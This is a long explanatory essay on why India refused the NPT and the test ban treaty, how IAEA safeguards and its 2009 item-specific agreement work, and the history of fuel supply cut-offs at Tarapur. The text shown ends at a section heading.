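# India's refusal of unequal nuclear treaties, its 2008 safeguards agreement, and what they mean for AI inspection

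## The two classes of states under the NPT, and how nuclear inspection works

India has never joined the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which five states may keep nuclear weapons and almost every other country has promised not to acquire them. Indian governments rejected the treaty and its inspections as unequal. Yet in 2009 India brought into force an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants. India alone decides which plants to list for inspection. Under the IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009), inspectors may keep visiting a listed plant until both sides agree that it is no longer of any nuclear use.

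India refused inspection on principle, but later accepted it permanently at sites it chose. Its reasons for both decisions have some bearing on advanced AI, where a handful of companies in two countries build the strongest systems and other governments may one day have to decide what they would open to an inspector. Those reasons are hard to understand without some knowledge of the treaty and of what inspectors do inside a nuclear plant.

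### A line drawn at 1 January 1967

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, divides states into two classes by date. Article IX defines a "nuclear-weapon State" as a country that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. China qualifies narrowly, having first tested in 1964. India first exploded a device in 1974, so the treaty classes it as a non-nuclear-weapon state even though it has nuclear weapons, and it could join only by giving them up. Changing the date would take an amendment, which under Article VIII needs the votes of a majority of all members, including all five nuclear-weapon states.

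A member's obligations under the NPT depend on whether it is one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. Under Article I, the five promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anybody or help any non-nuclear-weapon state make them. Under Article II, the other members promise not to make or acquire them. Article III requires only these other members to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. Safeguards are the accounts, measurements, cameras, seals and visits the agency uses to check that nuclear items stay in peaceful use. The five have no such duty, but each has voluntarily offered a list of facilities from which the IAEA may choose some to inspect, as Liou explains in *Legally bound*, a 2022 IAEA guide.

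Article III also bars members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment made specially for handling it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material involved is under safeguards. This rule covers sales to countries outside the treaty, including India. For years, most exporters thought it required safeguards only on the material involved in each sale, and they did not ask about the buyer's other nuclear activities.

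In exchange, Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination" and commits them all to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and know-how. Article VI commits all members, including the five nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

The treaty is much more exact about inspection than about disarmament, and much of India's complaint starts with this difference. The treaty's original members without nuclear weapons had to open talks on a safeguards agreement within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and had eighteen months from the start of those talks to bring the agreement into force. Article VI, which covers disarmament, has no timetable. It calls for the arms race to cease "at an early date", sets no date for disarmament, and gives nobody the job of checking.

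### How the same plant can serve power and weapons

The IAEA inspects nuclear power stations because nuclear power and nuclear bombs use the same materials. The first paragraph of the agency's 1968 safeguards rules, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), describes peaceful nuclear technology as "closely coupled" with the production of weapons material.

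About 7 in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, which splits easily when hit by a neutron (a small uncharged particle) and gives off heat and more neutrons. Nearly all the others are the slightly heavier uranium-238, which mostly doesn't split. Reactor operators hold the splitting at a steady rate and use the heat to make steam, whereas in a bomb the splitting grows uncontrollably in about a millionth of a second.

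Plutonium forms when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and becomes uranium-239, most of which decays into plutonium-239 within days. Plutonium-239 splits at least as readily as uranium-235, so it can be used for fuel or for a bomb. A reactor that burns ordinary uranium fuel makes some plutonium even if its operator doesn't want any.

Plutonium is of little use while it stays in used fuel, because it is mixed with leftover uranium and with waste radioactive enough to kill anyone who tried to steal it. Behind heavy shielding, a reprocessing plant chops up the fuel, dissolves it in acid and separates the plutonium chemically. The plutonium can then go to a fuel factory or a weapons laboratory. In India it has gone to both, according to a 2006 report by the US Congressional Research Service. The IAEA's planning figure for one bomb is 8 kilograms. *Reshaping the U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal to Lessen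 the Nonproliferation Losses*, a 2008 article in Arms Control Today, calls that figure conservative, since some analysts think advanced designs need only a few kilograms.

The grade of the plutonium matters somewhat. Fuel left in the reactor for only a short time yields nearly pure plutonium-239, known as weapons-grade. Power companies leave fuel in longer to get more energy from it, which lets heavier forms of plutonium build up and makes a bomb harder to design. But Arms Control Today still treats this reactor-grade plutonium as usable in weapons, and cites reports that India may have used some in one of its 1998 tests.

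Enrichment is the other route to a bomb, and it needs no reactor. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235 by removing uranium-238. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. If the plant removes 850 of the uranium-238 atoms, those 7 make up a little under 5 per cent of the remaining 150, which suits most of the world's power reactors. Removing another 142 leaves 8 atoms, 7 of them uranium-235, which is close to the 90 per cent that weapon designers prefer. Effort is only roughly proportional to the number of atoms removed, but a plant that has made reactor fuel has already done most of the work of making bomb material, and the same machines can do the rest.

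### India's three-stage programme

Any country with reactors has plutonium. India also had a reason unrelated to weapons to want a lot of separated plutonium. According to the Congressional Research Service, India had 0.8 per cent of the world's uranium and 32 per cent of its thorium, a metal that is useless as fuel until neutrons turn it into uranium-233. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who founded India's nuclear programme, drew up a plan to move from uranium to thorium.

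It begins with heavy-water reactors. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen and slows neutrons while absorbing very few, so these reactors can run on natural uranium and need no enrichment plant. Reprocessing their used fuel yields plutonium for breeder reactors, where a blanket of uranium-238 around the core absorbs escaping neutrons and produces more plutonium than the core consumes. Once there are enough breeders, they can irradiate thorium to make uranium-233, which fuels the last stage.

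Arms Control Today estimates that India's own uranium could produce 328 gigawatt-years of electricity in ordinary reactors, compared with 42,231 for breeders and 155,502 for thorium. A gigawatt-year is roughly what one large reactor produces in a year. These estimates assume that everything works, and progress has been slow. In 2008 the first commercial-scale breeder was due in 2011, but it reached first criticality, the start of a self-sustaining chain reaction, only on 6 April 2026. The government's announcement, the Press Information Bureau's *A New Chapter in India's Nuclear Journey* (2026), described this as India's entry into the second stage. The first stage is still growing. World Nuclear News' *First criticality for Indian plant* (2026) reports that a new 700-megawatt heavy-water reactor in Rajasthan started up on 30 November.

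The second stage of Bhabha's plan requires reprocessing, so a country that follows the plan in good faith will separate large amounts of plutonium. From outside, this looks much like a weapons programme.

### What inspectors can check

An inspector can't tell from the pipework what the owner means to do with the product. Most of the job is bookkeeping. For each plant and each period, the inspector wants to know:

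material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The operator keeps records of its nuclear material. Inspectors audit them, then weigh, count and sample the stock to see whether it matches. If nobody has taken anything, the difference should be close to zero. Between visits, inspectors rely on cameras and seals to show whether anyone has moved material. This works well at a reactor, where fuel comes in solid pieces that a person can count. It is harder at a reprocessing plant, where the plutonium is dissolved and flows through pipes, and every measurement has an error. If a plant separates 800 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements are accurate to 1 per cent, 8 kilograms could go missing within the margin of error, which is enough for a bomb by the IAEA's figure.

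Inspectors can check only the records they are entitled to see, which depends on the kind of agreement the state has signed. NPT members without nuclear weapons have comprehensive safeguards, while India has item-specific safeguards, a type that the IAEA used before the treaty existed. The comparison below uses Liou for the legal scope and the IAEA's published results for 2024.

| | Comprehensive safeguards | Item-specific safeguards |
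|---|---|---|
| What they cover | All nuclear material in all the country's peaceful activities | Only the facilities, material and equipment that the agreement specifies |
| Who decides what is covered | The treaty: the state must declare everything | The state, or the state and a foreign supplier, item by item |
| Who had them in 2024 | 182 states | India, Israel and Pakistan |
| The most the IAEA can conclude | All nuclear material in the country stayed in peaceful use | The items under safeguards stayed in peaceful use |

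The last row matters most. To reach the strong conclusion in the left-hand column, the IAEA must be satisfied that a country has no hidden material or plants. For that it needs an Additional Protocol, a supplement that gives inspectors more information, short-notice access to any building on a nuclear site, and the right to take environmental samples. Even with the protocol, the IAEA is slow to reach this conclusion. For 2024, it drew the strong conclusion for 75 states. For another 61 with the protocol, it was still looking into possible undeclared activity and could vouch only for what they had declared. The number of states with the strong conclusion was again 75 in the following year's results, according to an EU statement to the agency's board.

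A secret enrichment plant in Japan, an NPT member, would breach Japan's obligations, but India breaks no rule by keeping its enrichment plants off the list of facilities under safeguards. When the IAEA reports that everything under safeguards in India stayed in peaceful use, that finding doesn't cover the plants India left off the list. The Additional Protocol does little to close this gap, because a state with item-specific safeguards, such as India, may choose which of the protocol's measures to accept, as the IAEA explains, while a state with comprehensive safeguards must accept them all.

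A comprehensive agreement does not guarantee that inspectors can see everything. Iran has one, yet in June 2026 the IAEA's Director General told the agency's board that inspectors had been unable to verify 440 kilograms of Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year because they lacked information and access (IAEA, 2026). A state can also end its obligation to accept full inspection by leaving the NPT, which Article X allows on three months' notice, whereas India's agreement contains no right to leave on notice.

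### Inspectors and sellers

Exporting states, not the IAEA, decide who may buy a reactor. They coordinate through the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which sets common rules for nuclear trade by consensus, so one member can block a change. Suppliers set up the group in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. The plutonium for that test reportedly came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States, after India promised to use it peacefully. In 1992 the NSG made comprehensive safeguards, rather than safeguards on only the material sold, a condition of nuclear exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state.

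India could not meet that condition without opening its weapons programme. An agreement with the IAEA would not by itself get India back into the market, because the NSG also had to make an exception, so both bodies had to make a decision on India in 2008. The table includes both decisions, along with the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions and has still not entered into force. The 2014 date is the date of the IAEA circular containing India's Additional Protocol, as given in *Agreement Between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, the IAEA's online index of additions to the agreement.

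| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 July 1968 | The NPT opens for signature; India stays out |
| 1974 | India explodes its first nuclear device |
| 1996 | The CTBT opens for signature; India refuses to sign |
| May 1998 | India tests again and brings its weapons programme into the open |
| 18 July 2005 | US President George W. Bush and Indian Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announce civil nuclear cooperation |
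| 2 March 2006 | The two leaders announce the Separation Plan, which divides India's civilian facilities from its military ones |
| 1 August 2008 | The IAEA's Board of Governors approves India's safeguards agreement |
| September 2008 | The NSG exempts India from its demand for comprehensive safeguards |
| 2 February 2009 | India and the IAEA sign the safeguards agreement |
| 11 May 2009 | The safeguards agreement enters into force |
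| 31 July 2014 | The IAEA circulates the text of India's Additional Protocol |

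## Why India refused the NPT and the test ban treaty

India helped write the principles it later used to reject the NPT. On 19 November 1965 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 2028, which set out five principles for a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. India and seven other countries outside the American and Soviet alliances had pushed for them, according to *NPT@50* (Kumar, 2020), a study of the Indian archives.

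India based its argument mostly on two of the five principles. One was that a treaty should have "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between countries with and without the bomb. The other was that it should have no loopholes through which "nuclear or non-nuclear powers" could proliferate. Indian diplomats took "proliferate" to cover both new countries getting the bomb and the existing five nuclear powers building more and better ones, which they called vertical proliferation, so they saw a treaty that stopped only newcomers as incomplete. In *Statement re. Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, India's foreign minister, Chagla (1967), quoted all five principles to Parliament and said India would be willing to sign a treaty that met them, but that it should not be a "discriminatory or an unequal treaty".

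### Four objections to the 1968 treaty

V. C. Trivedi, India's delegate in Geneva, made India's case at length on 28 September 1967, in a speech printed in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967). The committee was negotiating the NPT and had received a joint draft from the United States and the Soviet Union a month before. The draft did not yet have articles on inspection or disarmament, so Trivedi could say what India wanted those articles to contain.

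The draft banned countries without nuclear weapons from making them, but on disarmament it offered only some hopeful words in its preamble. Trivedi saw no balance between "a platitude on the one hand and a prohibition on the other". He also thought a one-sided ban would fail. British and French delegates had warned that more countries would make bombs unless the existing nuclear powers stopped, and France and China had since made them. India wanted every country to promise to make no more nuclear weapons, which would have let the nuclear powers keep their existing arsenals but not add to them. Trivedi would have liked a disarmament programme too, but he accepted that the nuclear powers weren't ready for one and asked instead for a separate article affirming their "solemn resolve" to disarm.

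Trivedi said India would accept much wider inspection if it applied to every country. He thought mines, fuel factories and reactors posed little military danger on their own, and wanted controls on the plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. His amendment would have struck out the words "non-nuclear-weapon State" wherever the inspection article singled those states out. How far inspection went would then have depended on what the nuclear powers "are prepared to accept for themselves". He added that if any countries deserved suspicion, it was those that already had the weapons. India now keeps enrichment plants off its list of inspected facilities. These are the kind of plant Trivedi most wanted to control, though he wanted to control them in every country at once.

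India's third objection concerned peaceful nuclear explosions. In the 1960s American and Soviet engineers were studying how to use nuclear blasts to dig canals or free underground gas. The draft treaty barred non-nuclear countries from making any nuclear explosive, even for peaceful use, and the nuclear powers proposed to supply the blasts as a service. Trivedi called this a "super-commercial monopoly". Another Indian delegate, M. A. Husain, called it "atomic apartheid", as Kumar records. This was the weakest of India's objections, because a nuclear explosive made for digging could also be used to destroy a city.

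India's last objection was about security. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964. Members of the American and Soviet alliances could hope for a nuclear ally's protection, but India, as Chagla told Parliament, was "not under anybody's umbrella". In June 1968 the UN Security Council passed resolution 255, which offered the prospect of help to NPT members threatened with nuclear weapons. Indian officials had objected that the draft covered only countries that joined the treaty, that it expressed an intention without binding anyone, and that a veto could stop the Council from acting.

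The final treaty partly met Trivedi's demand on disarmament. Article VI obliges members to negotiate in good faith, and Article VIII provides for conferences to review how the treaty is working. As written, these commitments are at least as strong as the "solemn resolve" he had asked for. But the treaty did not stop the five nuclear powers from building more weapons. Only states without nuclear weapons had to accept inspection, and they were still banned from making nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes. On 12 June 1968 the General Assembly endorsed the text by 95 votes to 4, with India among 21 countries that abstained. India dismissed the disarmament clause as an "imperfect obligation with no sanction behind it".

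### What Indian officials wrote to each other

The government had decided to refuse the treaty before that debate. Top-secret papers from April 1968, since released from the files of Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's secretary, P. N. Haksar, show officials working out how to present a refusal they considered settled.

Husain (1968), who had earlier spoken of atomic apartheid, assessed India's public objections frankly in *Note from Ambassador M.A. Husain, 'NPT and Security Assurances'*. He called the demand that the five nuclear powers stop building weapons "purely tactical", noting that most countries did not share India's reading of resolution 2028 and that even Romania and Brazil, the treaty's keenest critics, had proposed no such amendment. He considered the distinction between peaceful and military explosions "scientifically untenable". India also objected to unequal inspection. The United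 States and Britain had offered to open their civilian plants, subject to national security, but Husain thought this offer almost worthless because a government could hide anything by calling it military. He still advised mentioning the objection lightly, because pressing it would only embarrass the Soviet Union, which refused to offer even that.

Husain also warned against making too much of the Chinese threat. If China appeared to be India's main reason for refusing, the nuclear powers might offer better security guarantees and remove that reason. Talk of the threat might also strengthen the demand at home for an Indian bomb.

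A committee of senior civil servants then decided that if other countries managed to improve the treaty, India should vote for the improvements and explain afterwards that they did not go far enough (Husain, 1968, *Telegram from Ambassador M.A. Husain, 'Non-Proliferation Treaty and Brief Answers'*). Haksar (1968) passed this on in *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty* and added in brackets, "it is safe to predict that they will not".

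Kumar concludes that India used idealism to cover the pursuit of its national interest, including the wish to keep a nuclear option open. The papers show that by April 1968 India's objections were no longer conditions that anyone could meet, but not that the officials thought the whole argument empty. Husain considered it "entirely justifiable" to press the nuclear powers on disarmament. Haksar, in a secret paper meant for the prime minister, wrote that the treaty added a new division to a world already divided by ideology and wealth, and that signing it would suggest progress where there was none. He claimed for India the same right to nuclear weapons as anybody else but called having them "neither necessary nor desirable". Some of this was for show even inside the government, since Haksar explained that he had added his opening paragraphs to keep the decision in line with past policy, but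 he seems to have believed much of it.

Ministers were also open with Indian voters about the security interest behind the refusal. Chagla assured Parliament that security would be the "paramount" consideration. In April 1967 Gandhi linked India's opposition to the treaty largely to Chinese atomic blackmail, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *India Against Ban*. She later told Parliament that the refusal rested on "enlightened self interest". Indian officials emphasized equality more in Geneva and New York than at home.

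### From the Action Plan of 1988 to the extension of 1995

Indian governments repeatedly proposed treaties that would bind every country. Jawaharlal Nehru called for a halt to nuclear testing in 1954, and later prime ministers renewed the call in 1978 and 1982 as part of wider disarmament programmes. *Negotiating the CTBT* traces this history. Arundhati Ghose, who wrote it, was India's chief negotiator on the test ban, so the article is a participant's defence, but it is useful on what India offered.

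The most complete offer was the Action Plan that Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi took to the UN in 1988, which aimed to eliminate all nuclear weapons in stages by 2010. The nuclear powers would stop making weapons and the material for them. All countries would conclude a test ban and a convention against using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and would end transfers of weapons, delivery systems and weapon-grade material. In return, countries without nuclear weapons would not acquire them. The plan kept the balance of obligations in resolution 2028 and added dates. It also set out terms on which India, which had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, would give up its own nuclear option. The nuclear powers did not take it up. A sceptic can say that India risked little by offering terms they were sure to refuse, and the plan alone is not enough to judge whether that is fair.

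The NPT had an initial term of 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it and for how long. Countries without nuclear weapons could have used that decision to press for disarmament. In 1995 they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely, with no legal conditions, alongside a political commitment to finish a test ban by 1996.

India, which had no vote, objected strongly to the extension. Ghose told the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that was negotiating the test ban, that it had legitimised nuclear weapons for a few states "for the foreseeable future and beyond". Her speech is in the United Nations' *Disarmament Conference Hears Further Calls for Rapid Conclusion of Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (1996). She overstated the legal point, because the extension prolonged the whole treaty, including Article VI, and in July 1996 the International Court of Justice unanimously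 found a duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament and to bring the talks to a conclusion. Her political case was better, because members could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse.

By contrast, Graham and Shaw (1998) attribute the NPT's extension partly to a belief that more nuclear-weapon states would harm international security. Thomas Graham led the American effort at the 1995 conference.

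### The test ban talks of 1996

In December 1995 India backed a General Assembly resolution that supported finishing the test ban treaty within months, but by August 1996 it was blocking the text. India attributed the change to three things that the draft contained or left out.

The draft test ban treaty had no timetable for disarmament. The Acronym Institute reported that India submitted three working papers in January 1996, partly to tie the treaty's preamble and entry into force to a timetable for eliminating nuclear weapons. Indian ministers argued that without one, a test ban would be an end in itself, and the five nuclear powers would keep their weapons while newcomers lost the means of developing theirs. John Holum, who headed the US arms control agency, thought this was a pretext. In a speech quoted in Outlook India's *India spells out its terms*, he said that a threat to the test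 ban "masquerades as even deeper devotion to arms control".

India also objected that the draft banned only nuclear explosions, which left countries free to do a lot of other weapons research. In a subcritical test, for example, scientists use ordinary explosives to compress plutonium but never reach a self-sustaining chain reaction. They can also model a whole weapon on a computer. Such work is far more useful to a country that can check its models against hundreds of past explosions, as the United States could, than to one that has done a single test. India wanted the word "explosion" removed so that the treaty would cover tests of every kind. Outlook India's *The scope of CTBT* quotes Ghose saying that the draft amounted to a "nuclear weapon test explosion ban treaty". India was right that countries with more past tests had an advantage, but nobody could have verified the ban it wanted,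 even though India insisted in general that disarmament be verifiable. Monitoring stations can detect an underground explosion by the shaking of the ground, but they can't detect a computer simulation.

The clause on entry into force caused the most anger. Under Article XIV, the CTBT takes effect only when 44 named countries, including India, have ratified it. India's foreign minister, Gujral (1996), told Parliament in *Statement re: Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* that the new clause appeared on 28 June, after India had announced that it would not sign and, on 26 June, had withdrawn its monitoring stations from the planned detection network. Ghose told the conference that no country should lose its right to decide freely whether to join a treaty, according to a press release from the United Nations (1996).

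The timing supports India's suspicion that some governments had aimed the clause at it, although France told the Conference on Disarmament that it had wanted a demanding entry rule from the outset, because every state with military nuclear capabilities ought to be in the treaty. The clause put India under no legal duty, since a treaty can't bind a country that has not agreed to it. Article XIV in effect gave India a veto over everyone else's test ban. The harm to India was political, because any country named in the clause takes the blame for the delay. Under the same article, the states that have ratified may meet after three years to consider how to speed up the treaty's entry into force.

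The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, so India was able to block the text there in August. Supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopts resolutions by majority, and won the vote on 10 September by 158 to 3. The American delegate, Stephen Ledogar, had called India "insincere" and said it opposed the ban only to keep its nuclear option, RFE/RL (1996) reported. India's UN ambassador, Prakash Shah, answered such charges by pointing to 1954 and saying that India would still negotiate a ban linked to a disarmament timetable, according to the United Nations' *In progress at UNHQ* (1996). Some Indians agreed with Ledogar about the motive. In *The Pralay Mythology*, a debate printed in the Indian magazine Outlook India, one speaker says that a harder effort might have got the goal of disarmament into the treaty, "but the fact is that we had no intention of going along with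 CTBT".

### "Nuclear apartheid" and the tests of 1998

On 11 and 13 May 1998 India set off five nuclear devices. Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee's government, which had come to power in March, ordered the tests. His adviser Jaswant Singh defended them that autumn in the American journal Foreign Affairs, using the old argument about balance to justify having the bomb.

In *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, Singh (1998) noted that the five nuclear powers say their weapons keep them safe, and that their allies accept this reasoning and rely on those weapons for protection. By his account, this arrangement covered North America, Europe, Russia, Japan, South Korea and Australasia, while China looked after itself and only Africa and southern Asia were left out. He called these double standards of national security "a sort of international nuclear apartheid" and asked why deterrence would work in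 the West but not in India. He argued that the world could have either disarmament for all or equal security for all. In his view, the 1995 extension of the NPT had ruled out disarmament, so India had to provide for its own security.

Singh also made a regional argument. China had helped Pakistan's weapons programme, which he considered a flagrant breach of the NPT, and the United States had let it pass. India had therefore stayed out of a treaty that did not restrain the two neighbours that worried it most. This argument is better than the one about apartheid because it would hold even if the NPT's terms were perfectly fair.

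Singh also made a concession that undercuts India's 1996 case against the CTBT. After the tests, India declared a voluntary moratorium, and Singh wrote that it now accepted the substance of the treaty and that only the signature was missing. Yet the treaty still had no disarmament timetable, it still allowed laboratory research, and its list of 44 countries was unchanged. The difference was that India now had data from five more tests. India has still not signed, and it remains free to end its self-declared moratorium. But if the treaty's unfairness had been India's main objection, it would have objected just as much in June 1998 as in April, before the tests.

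Historians and critics have offered several other motives. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the 1998 tests to a new agreement among Indian leaders that the bomb was essential to security, and to the public's desire for international recognition; another government might well have done the same. A writer in the South Asian magazine Himal disputed even the security motive, arguing that India was militarily safer in 1998 than ten years before and that the tests broke its own doctrine, under which nuclear deterrence was "abhorrent". Strobe Talbott, who negotiated with Singh for the United States after the tests, gave more weight to the quarrel over rules, and in Brookings' *Engaging India* (2016) he describes the tests as a result of differences that had long festered.

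On the evidence, national interest explains India's decisions better than its objection to unequal treaties does. Officials had chosen to refuse the NPT before they saw the final text, and India softened towards the test ban as soon as it had tested nuclear weapons. But the objection gave governments of different parties a position they could defend for thirty years, both at home and among other countries that resented the NPT. It probably also made signing harder for any prime minister who might have wanted to.

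### Three claims that are often run together

A government can have selfish reasons for making a sound argument, so India's argument should be judged separately from its motives. India argues that the rules are unequal, that unequal rules are illegitimate, and that it may therefore keep the option of building weapons.

The NPT is plainly unequal because it assigns different duties to two classes of country. Its defenders generally accept this and reply that both classes gain. The CTBT bans the same explosions for every member, but its effects are unequal, since by Singh's count the five recognized nuclear-weapon states had already carried out more than 2,000 tests. Many fair rules affect people unequally, so India had a harder case to make against the CTBT than against the NPT.

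It is harder to say whether unequal rules are illegitimate. Defenders of the NPT point out that most countries joined it freely. In the 1968 debate, Finland's delegate, speaking for the sponsors, described support for the treaty's main purpose as nearly unanimous, according to a United Nations record. India answered that many of those countries could agree at little risk. Trivedi had said that some states felt safe because of their alliances or geography, and that a treaty had to protect the others too. That is true of West Germany or Japan, but it doesn't explain why Sweden and Nigeria joined, since both sat with India among the non-aligned members of the Geneva committee. South Africa's choice is even harder for India's argument to explain. It had built nuclear bombs, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. At the meeting where Ghose attacked the extension, South Africa's delegate said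 that the test ban was part of carrying out Article VI. He wanted disarmament as Ghose did, but saw it as a reason to sign.

The defenders also argue that everyone benefits when fewer countries have the bomb, including those that promise not to build one. In a memorandum to India, published by the National Security Archive, Canada argued that halting the spread of nuclear weapons would make a fundamental contribution to peace. Trivedi replied that nothing would halt the spread unless the five stopped building nuclear weapons. He was mostly wrong. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than fifty years later, there are nine. Nobody knows how much the treaty contributed to this. India benefited least, because its strongest rival was one of the five.

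Many countries agreed to the NPT and benefited from it, which gives the treaty a good claim to legitimacy among its members. But it doesn't bind a country that never agreed to it. India's 1998 nuclear tests broke no treaty, as Singh pointed out.

The claim that India may keep a weapons option does not follow from the other two. If it is wrong for five countries to threaten the rest with nuclear weapons, adding a sixth makes matters worse. Countries would be equal if none of them had the bomb or if all of them did, and for decades India said it wanted none to have it. In 1967 Trivedi said that the non-aligned countries "do not believe in nuclear weapons". To justify the tests, Singh needed the further premise that a country may arm itself when others refuse to disarm and it faces a serious threat. Many people would accept that premise, but it concerns self-defence and would apply equally well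 if the NPT had never existed. It also applies to other countries. Singh acknowledged that Pakistan, too, was now a nuclear-weapon state, and his reasoning leaves India little ground for objecting to Pakistan's bomb itself, rather than to the Chinese help in making it.

### What India asks for in 2026

India still describes its aim much as Trivedi did. On 29 September 2026, Sibi George, a senior Indian diplomat, told a UN meeting that India wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons through "universal, non-discriminatory and verifiable" disarmament, according to IANS's *India reaffirms commitment to nuclear weapons-free world at UN meeting* (2026). Manish Tewari, a member of parliament speaking for India, repeated the formula in the General Assembly's disarmament committee on 19 October.

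The rest of Tewari's speech shows how much India's position has changed. He asked for a "step-by-step process", according to IANS's *India offers to put no-first-use of nuclear weapons commitment into multilateral legal agreement* (2026), whereas Ghose had demanded talks on a fixed timetable within the year. He did still cite a 2006 Indian working paper that calls for a time-frame. Times of Oman's *India calls for legally binding framework for nuclear disarmament at UN* (2026) quotes him calling India "a responsible nuclear weapon state". He also offered binding promises never to use nuclear weapons first or against countries that have none. In 1968 Indian officials had dismissed the nuclear powers' assurances as too weak, but Tewari argued that India's own would strengthen the non-proliferation regime.

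He also said that the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons creates no obligations for India. That treaty bans nuclear weapons for all its members equally, so its form is close to what India used to ask for. But no nuclear-armed country has joined it, so India can fairly say that it isn't universal. If India joined, it would have to give up its weapons while China and Pakistan kept theirs.

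## Supply cut-offs and the bargain of 2005

Staying outside the NPT hurt India mainly through lost trade. India lost little in the 1960s, because sellers of nuclear equipment asked to inspect only what they had sold. It lost more after its 1974 test, and by 2005 it was not producing enough uranium to run its reactors at full power. That shortage is a large part of why India, after refusing unequal inspection for almost forty years, offered to open some of its plants to inspectors.

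### Tarapur

As early as 1963, India was willing to accept inspectors in exchange for something it needed. France had offered it reactors free of inspection. For its first nuclear power station, at Tarapur, India instead chose two American reactors, which came with some inspection and a favourable loan from the US Export-Import Bank, according to *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion*, a study published by the Wilson Center.

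The Tarapur reactors burn enriched uranium, which India could not make at the time. Under the 1963 agreement, reprinted in the IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971), the United States would sell India all the enriched uranium the reactors needed for thirty years, and India would use no other. India put on record that it accepted inspection only because the reactors would burn nothing but American fuel, a view the United States did not share. In 1971 the IAEA took over the checks from American officials. V. C. Trivedi, who had attacked unequal inspection in Geneva four years earlier, signed for India. The terms were less one-sided than the NPT's, since the agency could also check any Tarapur plutonium that the United States bought back.

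After India's 1974 test, Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. The act required comprehensive safeguards, which India refused, for significant nuclear exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state, including exports under contracts already signed. In 1980 two shipments for Tarapur, about 38 tons of fuel according to a U.S. Senate hearing, were waiting for export licences. The American nuclear regulator refused the licences, and President Carter overruled it. The House of Representatives voted to stop the sale, but a similar motion failed in the Senate by 46 votes to 48, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. The United States sent no fuel after these two shipments, and India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, later said that only one of them had arrived.

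Rao argued that a law passed in 1978 could not undo an agreement made in 1963. American officials replied that Congress would not let them supply the fuel. In July 1982 Washington proposed that France supply Tarapur instead, on the 1963 terms. *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982), the record of a debate that October in the Rajya Sabha, India's upper house, shows that some members distrusted the idea. Piloo Mody thought it "somewhat childish" to keep insisting on an agreement that the Americans had made clear they would not carry out. Jaswant Singh, who would later defend the 1998 tests, asked why India should rely on France when it had waited six to eight years for French fuel for another reactor.

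France then asked for safeguards to continue in some form after 1993, when the agreement ran out. Rao told members that India would not agree. India maintained that its obligations ended with the contract, even when Tarapur was short of fuel; one member said the plant was running at 40 to 50 per cent of capacity. French fuel arrived in May 1983. Ten years later, with the agreement about to expire, France announced that it would stop supplying fuel. Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993) reported that some Indian officials suspected a ploy to make India sign the NPT. China supplied the plant next, and then Russia did from 2001 until 2004, when other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) insisted that Russia stop.

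Tarapur survived, but the promise to supply it with fuel for thirty years had lasted only seventeen. Indian politicians remembered this. In a debate in the Lok Sabha (2006), India's lower house, a member cited Tarapur and predicted that the Americans would again find "some reason or the other" to stop the fuel.

### Canada and the suppliers' group

Canada had more reason than the United States to feel cheated in 1974, since the plutonium reportedly came from a reactor Canada had supplied. It suspended nuclear cooperation within days and ended it in 1976. Losing Canadian help could have hurt India more than losing American fuel, because most of India's planned reactors followed a Canadian heavy-water design. But *India's Nuclear Separation Plan* (Squassoni 2006) points out that Canada had already handed over the blueprints. Canada built the first two reactors of this type, in Rajasthan, and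 India then built eleven more by itself.

Canada's withdrawal slowed India's nuclear programme, but it also made the programme more independent and harder to inspect, which Canada had not wanted. The Rajasthan reactors came under IAEA safeguards because a foreign supplier had asked for inspections. The reactors India built itself had no foreign supplier to make that request, and most of them stayed closed to inspectors.

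The NSG began work in 1975 and published its first export rules in 1978, but its members could still sell to India until the 1992 rule on comprehensive safeguards. NPT members endorsed that rule at their 1995 conference. The rule had two exceptions. Russia used the one for contracts signed before 1992 to build two large reactors at Kudankulam in southern India. In 2006 it invoked the other, for help with reactor safety, to resume fuel deliveries to Tarapur, which reportedly dismayed many other NSG members.

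### Too little uranium

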